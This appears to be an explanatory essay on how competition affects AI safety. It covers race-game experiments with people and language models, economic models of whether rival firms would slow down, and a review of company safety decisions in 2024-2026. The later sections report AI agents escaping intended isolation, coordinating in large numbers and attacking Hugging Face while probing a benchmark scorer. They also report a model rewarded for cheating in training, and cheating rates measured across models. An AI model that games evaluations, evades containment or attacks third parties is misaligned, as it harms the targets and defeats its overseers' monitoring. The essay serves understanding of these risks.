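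The experiment also can't show how much competition itself contributed to unsafe choices. Every player had a rival and played for the same prize, so there was no group playing alone to compare them with. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival, because it had a higher immediate payoff.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. Each model played against another copy of itself, which produced 60 records of play per model. People chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds. GPT-5-nano chose it in 17%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

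Most of the models also behaved much more uniformly than people did. An algorithm that grouped similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a difference that its average doesn't show.

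Game theory also predicts a sharp switch. In a model where players tend to copy strategies that earn more, the predicted rate of Unsafe play went from 99% to 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rose. People's choices changed far less. A language model that responds strongly to risk may therefore match the theory better than people do and be a poor guide to what human executives would do.

The models were also very sensitive to instructions. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues added a description of the company executive's attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models were following a description in the prompt, so this does not mean that they had strong preferences about risk. But if a company lets AI agents make development decisions, a few words from a manager could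 change how much risk the agents take.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. These results do not settle the theorists' dispute about the effect of extra rivals, because adding players also changed the payoffs.

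Falling behind had no consistent effect either. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a bold executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the second result arose because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, so more of the leaders were players already inclined to make them.

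Some models may not understand the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the position after a move only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The test did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, which may do better.

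### From players to companies

These games are most useful for testing mechanisms. The human experiment suggests that cutting corners can spread from one competitor to another even when neither is unusually willing to take risks. It cannot show how often this happens among AI companies, which have to consider lawyers, regulators and their reputations, and can talk to one another. A company can also change course over several years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two firms that can pause and resume at any time.

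The setback in the experiment also differed from the disaster in most of the models because it harmed only the winner. If losing players could also have lost everything, some might have tried harder to keep the race safe, while others might have decided that their caution was pointless. Players saw their exact risk beside options labelled "Safe" and "Unsafe". AI companies rarely have such clear information, so a manager under pressure can sincerely believe that skipping a test is harmless.

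The models of racing and both experiments assume that safety makes a company slower or weaker, but some safety work does not. Training that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, so competition may lead companies to do more of it. Competition is more likely to reduce precautions that customers do not notice, such as testing for rare catastrophes or delaying a release until outside experts have examined the system.

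## When would rival developers slow down by choice?

In most race models, each company makes one choice and cannot change it. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course, so one might slow down in the hope that others will follow. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes January 2026 comments by two chief executives on a joint pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

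In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the same two economists ask whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without anyone enforcing a deal. They find that this depends on how the danger of racing compares with the extra profit from racing. Over a wide range of danger, they find, it also depends on what each company expects the other to do.

### A race against a safety threshold

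In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, the highest capability that people can handle safely, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster at any given moment stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold.

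A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate:

e^(αA − βA′)

Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Pacing in this model means rising with the threshold, at speed g. Two tied firms that follow the pacing strategy race up to the threshold and then match its speed. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader holds back if waiting is worthwhile. A firm at full speed may therefore be closing a gap rather than defecting.

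The hazard can grow during a race, so the paper summarises it as an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. The main theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms cannot keep pacing forever |
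| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing pacing with racing for two tied firms at the threshold. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk if they pace, and at rate α − β until disaster strikes if they race. Both firms prefer the race when the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β), exceeds the effective hazard. Either firm can do at least as well by racing alone, because it faces the same risk as in a joint race and its rival is no further ahead.

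The upper cutoff applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race regardless. Slowing to speed g reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profit. The leader gains only a period without risk, so slowing is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

The range between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. In that range, the firms would do better if both slowed down, but neither would slow down against a rival that never does.

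### Why one firm's restraint can fail

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* works through a case in which α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and r is 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. For two tied firms at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 periods of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448.

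Now suppose one firm is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to speed 1/2 while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 periods. The leader's profits over that time are worth 0.1504. Discounting and the rival's gains reduce whatever follows to 0.5488 of its value at that point. If the rival then paces too, slowing is worth 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.3699. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and slowing is worth 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396.

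| Leader's choice | Rival paces after catching up | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
| Race | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

A leader that slows down alone does worse than if it had raced, because it gains a short safe interval but gives up a lasting lead. The loss is only about 1.5% of what racing would bring, while the gain if the rival follows is about 7%. In this example, the leader would need only modest trust in its rival, since slowing down would be the better choice if it put the chance of the rival following at more than about 17%.

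A larger lead makes restraint harder, because the leader has more to give up and must wait longer for its rival. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, a leader that is more than 0.29 ahead will race forever, even if it is sure that its rival would pace after catching up. At a lead of 0.29, the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. At a hazard of 0.55, just above the lower cutoff, a leader that earns only about 6% more than its rival will refuse to wait.

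Restraint can also come too late. Firms past the threshold would have to pause until safety caught up, and they would remain in danger while they waited. With a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms would pause only if the wait was shorter than about an eighth of a period. If the wait was longer, they would race forever, because they would lose growth by pausing and still be in danger.

Firms that don't trust each other can still agree to pace by threatening to race forever if either one breaks away. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that, when the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, this arrangement works exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to a joint race at every point. The result also holds for many other profit formulas. The threat is credible only if a firm would be willing to race once its rival has started, and the limit on the hazard ensures this.

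Cooperation between firms is not always safe. If a firm's profit grows fast enough at full speed to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, both firms can earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races past the threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. This exposes everyone else to a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

### Faster safety work and more patient firms

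Faster safety progress makes racing more attractive by making it less dangerous, because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. But it also lets firms that pace go faster, so they give up less growth. The second effect is stronger provided that the hazard does not accelerate with distance from the threshold.

In the worked case, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance. If safety progresses faster, with g rising from 0.5 to 0.75, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.54, but the upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.5. The hazard is then above the cutoff, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. But with the same profit and discount rates, if the hazard rose by less than 4 for each unit of distance, always racing would remain an equilibrium even if safety progressed almost as fast as a racing firm.

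Gan's result is less encouraging. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their original speed. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can advance as fast as safety does without any risk, while Gan's companies run some risk in every month of development. In Gan's model, better safety research therefore mainly reduces the added risk of going faster.

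More patient firms have more reason to choose pacing because they give more weight to the later years of a race, when they are far above the threshold and the danger is greatest. In the worked case, if the firms become more patient and r falls from 3 to 2, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would not move the cutoffs.

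The danger itself may make people less patient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which people who face a higher existential risk discount the future more and invest less in reducing that risk. An AI company's investors may also want returns sooner than its founders do.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this delay as a lag L before a model becomes visible and starts to affect profit and risk. A firm that secretly starts to race gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

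Suppose that the profit rates are as before and the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Cheating on an agreement to pace is then worth:

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, the value of cheating is 0.345, the same as that of an open race. It rises with the lag and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. Above this cutoff, L*, each firm does better by cheating, and pacing cannot last. At a hazard of 0.6, L* is only about 0.09. If a period is a year, the cutoff falls from about seven months to about one.

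Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is moderate, between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because each firm would rather stay at the threshold than race ahead, even if its rival would never retaliate.

With any lag, however, joint racing is still an equilibrium for two tied firms, even when the danger is high. If one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the slower firm loses profit without reducing the risk. Above the upper cutoff, the theorem rules out always racing because a firm with even a small lead could lower the risk by slowing down, and would want to.

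Firms can gain from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way to do this is to accept an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to the company. A firm that wants to slow down has a reason to accept one even if no law requires it, because its rival will not slow down if it suspects the firm is hiding a lead.

### More firms, less certainty and a finish line

The model has only two firms. Suppose a third joins the worked case and each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at rate β. If all three race, the harm from a firm's two rivals cancels the gain from its own progress (2 − 1 − 1 = 0), so all three would prefer pacing at any level of hazard. But a leader whose rivals always race would still slow down only if the hazard was above 1. An extra rival can therefore widen the range of hazard levels at which firms want joint restraint but none will slow down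 alone.

Gan finds that when companies choose separately, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. The number of companies also affects how rivals respond when one slows down slightly. With two companies, the other always slows a little too. With three or four, rivals slow only if the prize for commercial leadership is large enough compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins: more than three times as large with three companies, and more than eight times as large with four. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

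In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm slows its rivals by credibly committing to caution before they choose their own pace. A leader's commitment does not slow a rival that has already decided to race.

With more than two firms, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is still possible if stopping is permanent and everyone sees it at once. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from further development and disappears when every firm has stopped. At some level of capability, a firm would stop even if its rivals stood still. When the firms reach that level, each knows that if it stops, the others will see this and stop in turn, until the last one has no reason to go on. AI companies can restart development, so they cannot easily assure one another that they have stopped for good.

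A more doubtful assumption is that the firms know where the safety threshold is. Pacing is attractive in the model because it carries no risk. If the firms were unsure of the threshold, pacing would also carry some hazard, and the case for it would depend on how much more hazardous racing was. With a constant racing hazard of 0.9 and a pacing hazard of 0.5, the difference would be 0.4, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so the firms would race. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, although companies fund much of the research and each might prefer to let the other pay for it.

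The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, so it takes a high risk to make them slow down. Suppose racing together would make both firms' profits grow 30 percentage points a year faster than pacing would. Tied firms would then keep pacing only if the effective hazard was at least 0.3 a year, which means about a 26% chance of disaster each year. Most people would want a company to slow down at a much lower risk.

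*Cooperating against Catastrophe* acknowledges that firms would slow down more readily if they considered the harm to society. If the hazard is constant, a company that considered a disaster ten times as bad as losing its profits would treat a hazard of 0.09 as if it were 0.9. Executives and employees would presumably suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so counting only profit probably understates their reasons for restraint. How much those reasons affect a company's decisions depends on who controls it.

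The model also has no final prize for any firm to win, and profits change smoothly with capability. If the first firm to build a superintelligence could shut out its rivals for good, a firm close to building one would have little to fear from their threats to race later. Roussel and colleagues include a prize of this kind in their model of two states and find that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither state can be confident that racing to build it would succeed.

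### When one firm thinks the risk is low

Although real developers disagree about the hazard, both firms in the model agree on it. Each firm's choice depends on its own estimate of the hazard, so the model's formulas also show how disagreement would affect those choices.

Suppose, in the worked case, that firm A puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and firm B puts it at 0.3. B values pacing at 0.4 and racing at 1/(2 + 0.3) = 0.435, so it races whatever A does. A now faces a rival that never slows, and its own estimate is below the upper cutoff of 1, so A races too, even though it still puts the hazard at 0.9. If B had also put the hazard at 0.9, the two could have paced together.

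If A estimated the hazard at 1.5, it would slow down while it was ahead. But if its lead were 0.1, B, which is less worried, would catch up after only 0.2 periods. B would then set the frontier, and A could no longer lower the risk by holding back on its own.

The firms' estimates do not need to match exactly. If B's estimate were 0.6, B would value racing at 0.385 and still prefer pacing. Each firm's estimate has to be above the lower cutoff, so whether pacing can last depends on the firm that worries least. Roussel and colleagues make the related point that states act on the danger they perceive rather than the actual danger. Evidence of risk therefore encourages restraint more if it persuades the most optimistic developer than if it further alarms one that already wants to slow down.

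A firm may also be unsure what its rival thinks. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Racing to Ruin* by supposing that a rival might be a type that never stops. They have an irrational firm in mind, but a firm that sincerely believed the risk was negligible would act the same way. In the model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay.

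In the paper's example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be willing to stop. Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, two willing firms will probably stop. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that racing forever is worth only about 1.2, compared with 10 for stopping together.

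Getting news sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help firms slow down. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner, but it also makes waiting more attractive, because the firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If each firm sees an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, they can stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather wait for proof, and both race to disaster. A firm gains enough from stopping first to rule out an endless race between two willing firms only when news takes less than 0.6 periods.

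## What has competition done to AI companies so far?

Theorists can remove a rival from a model, but nobody can observe how OpenAI or Google would have acted without close competitors. Anyone using their record as evidence of what competition does therefore has to ask whether they would have made the same decisions anyway. In a few cases there is direct evidence, because someone inside a company named rivals as the reason for a decision. Most of the evidence shows only that a company was in a hurry, and companies also hurry to please investors or meet a manager's deadline.

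### Departures, shorter tests and new safety policies

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in which they described the dangers of advanced AI and said that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight (Burga, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, 2024).

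These complaints came from well-placed people, but they are weak evidence about competition. The critics blamed products and money, which would also matter to a company with no rivals, and people who resign tend to be unhappier than those who stay. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so in this case a competitor gave a safety researcher another place to work.

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" about the 2019 launch of its language model GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage argued that a new OpenAI post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, which would change the burden of proof. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. The newspaper's sources linked this to OpenAI's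 wish to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can quickly check for known dangers, but they are less likely to reveal new ones.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, in the same month, April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

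Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of measuring when a model becomes dangerous.

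These policy changes are the clearest evidence that competition affects safety standards, because both companies named their rivals. OpenAI's clause shows that the company wanted permission to lower a safeguard, but not that it has lowered one. The reasoning behind the clause resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful company sets the risk for everyone, so others add no danger by lowering their standards to match. That holds only if one careless system creates all the danger. If each careless system had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, adding a second would raise the total risk from 10% to 19%.

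A warning that OpenAI may match a rival's lower standards could still discourage the rival from cutting safeguards, because the rival would gain less by doing so. But the threat works only if each company can tell when the other has lowered its standards, and outsiders can rarely see all of a company's safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier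 AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not looking for the benchmark's answers as early accounts had said. The agents had already found a way to produce the answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer never checked how answers were reached, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

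OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to training. During a run that contributed to the main model involved, the model cheated in increasingly complex ways, and the training process rewarded the cheating. The test then gave the agents problems they had little hope of solving honestly. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had allowed them an unusually large amount of computing power to keep trying.

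OpenAI was also slow to notice the problem. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this behaviour was. They fixed part of the security problem, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

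Competition explains some of these failures better than others. AI systems were cheating for rewards a decade ago, long before the present race, and OpenAI's own account describes a game-playing agent that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. A company with no rivals could have trained the same habit into its models. Competition is a more plausible reason for testing such capable models with weak monitoring, or for resuming the tests before anyone had connected the early signs. However, organisations in no hurry also fail to pass warnings to the people who need them.

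The independent investigation could not settle this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The earlier training incidents and the company's response were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. They could therefore explain the agents' reasons much better than the managers' reasons.

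Other companies have had similar trouble. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models. Competition could explain why several companies have the same problem, but so could the similar ways in which they train their models.

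### Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the break-in. The article, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

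This is the strongest evidence that haste weakened a precaution, because the executives gave the release date as their reason, and the employees had identified a weakness that OpenAI later admitted. Better monitoring might not have stopped the agents, but it would probably have revealed them sooner. It is less clear why the date was so important. The executives mention no competitor in their reported reply, and a company can set itself a deadline for many reasons.

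The Times also reported neglect of security that had little to do with releases. Independent researchers found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and could have exposed customers' chats. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. Fixing such flaws need not delay a new model. The neglect therefore suggests that OpenAI's managers paid too little attention to security in general, though a company that puts most of its effort into beating rivals might neglect security in the same way.

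David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, helped to draft the company's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, which 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) summarises in Chinese, Robinson said that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next without the careful controls it needed. The same article mentions a researcher leaving Anthropic who blamed competition directly, saying that AI companies' desire for a technical lead was overriding safety. Two people's judgements cannot establish what drives whole companies, but Robinson had unusually good access to OpenAI's safety work.

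OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at about the same time. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. They also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that it had not abandoned the commitment.

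According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without knowing what information the three shared and what the company's rules allowed.

Rivalry could have played a part on either account. A company has more reason to punish careless handling of information when competitors could use what leaks. A company worried about its reputation could use confidentiality as an excuse to silence critics. Either way, the dismissals may have made other employees more reluctant to speak to outside evaluators, who depend on candid conversations with staff.

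### Is capability outrunning control?

The best outside evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff reached this figure by working at Anthropic over eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data.

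METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

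METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, then on a simple reading AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and everything else for about 0.2. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. AI tools would speed up research even at a company with no competitors, so faster progress is not in itself a sign of a race. Competition affects how soon a company adopts the tools and whether it uses the time they save to check its work.

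In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it left out most of the company's doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

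Competition had a clearer effect on what the public could learn. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Someone worried about a race might approve, since publishing the information could accelerate it. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement on a figure they cannot check. METR did publish the overall rate, which a competitor would most want to know when deciding whether Anthropic was racing ahead.

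By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October, as Decrypt reported, that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index was rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

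By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the process ran without people and stressed that they would continue to oversee it, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

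The two statements can both be true. AI might do a large share of the work while the index rises no faster than before, for example if each further advance has become harder to achieve. Progress could also have sped up between October and November, but a few weeks is too short to tell. An executive discussing successful products with a newspaper has a reason to make the technology sound impressive, and a company describing its risks has a reason to sound calm. The October figures deserve more weight because they are measurements, though Google made them itself.

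The products were the four Gemini 4 models. Faisal dates their release between 13 October and 18 November, a little over five weeks, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four releases in seven weeks. Competition may explain this pace, or Google may have been completing a range for different customers, since the models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. The release dates do not show whether Google tested each model less thoroughly than it used to, so they are not by themselves evidence of lower safety standards.

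Even a reliable figure for capability would not show whether the ability to control AI is keeping pace, and nobody has an agreed measure of control to compare with the capability index. Suppose that capability and control both used to rise by one unit a year. If capability now rises by 1.9 units and control still rises by one, a gap of 0.9 units opens in the first year. If AI speeds up safety research just as much, no gap opens. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have shown how much computing power Anthropic used for safety, but not how much that work achieved.

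The break-in is therefore better evidence that control had fallen behind capability, at least at OpenAI, which had agents that could attack other companies before it had monitoring that could detect them. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing across the industry, because METR's count of 44 incidents does not show whether incidents became more common or companies got better at finding them.

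### Rivals that behave differently

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, found very large differences between AI agents in how often they cheated in 25 test scenarios. If every company were lowering its standards to match the least careful one, we might expect their models to misbehave at similar rates.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
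|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The companies compete for many of the same customers and staff, so competition alone is unlikely to explain why one model cheated almost 80 times as often as another. Google has models near both ends of the table. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, although both presumably faced much the same commercial pressure. How a company builds and trains a particular model evidently greatly affects how often it cheats.

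OpenAI's model had the lowest rate less than five months after the Hugging Face break-in. The company may have learned from the incident, and competition can reward that kind of safety work because few customers would want an agent known for cheating. But Gray Swan tested a released model in set scenarios, while the model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal one running with fewer safeguards. Models may also behave better when they detect a test. The low rate is encouraging about the released model, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's unreleased systems.

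Differences between companies also don't rule out a general decline. Some cars are much safer than others, yet pressure to cut costs could make all of them less safe than they would otherwise be. Gray Swan's results are evidence against a uniform race to the bottom, but they cannot show how often these models would have cheated if their developers had had another six months.

### Technical difficulty, management and money

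Some of these failures would be hard to prevent at any pace of development. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A company with no competitors would face the same problem but have more time to work on it. Competition makes such problems much more dangerous, because a solution may take a year when a company believes it has only three months.

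Other critics mainly blame management. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the Times that the company had poor security and a sloppy training process that made its models prone to dangerous behaviour. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary that includes his remarks, adds that OpenAI had more worrying incidents than its competitors. Employees said that OpenAI's president and its head of information security made most everyday security decisions, with little involvement from the chief executive, Sam Altman. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took every safety report seriously but knew it had to improve faster.

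If rivals under similar pressure had fewer incidents, OpenAI's own choices probably mattered. But Kokotajlo added that the other companies were not much better. The count also depends on how carefully each company looks for incidents and how much it discloses, so a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings can appear worse than one that does neither.

The security specialist Joshua Saxe combined the two explanations in the same article. He described OpenAI as a laboratory that had grown extremely fast in four years and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its own systems. Fast growth could weaken security even at a company that cared about it, because new staff and computer systems arrive faster than anyone can organise them. But OpenAI chose to grow that fast, and fear of falling behind is one likely reason.

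Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames greed and argues that OpenAI should replace its management. That might help if other managers would have listened to the two employees. It would help less if delaying a release soon lost OpenAI customers to Google or Anthropic, because the new managers would face the same choice.

Investors' influence on particular decisions is harder to trace, since neither the reported emails nor OpenAI's account of the break-in mentions them. Investors would want early revenue even from a company with no rivals, but a six-month delay would cost them much less if customers couldn't switch to a competitor. Investors who value OpenAI for its lead over Google would also press it to stay ahead, so some investor pressure is itself a result of competition.

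## Does "a rival will build it anyway" justify speed?

Some government officials also want American AI companies to hurry, because they fear that China will build the same systems if the United States slows down. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Aschenbrenner makes the case at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

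1. A rival will build superintelligence however slowly the leading country goes.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
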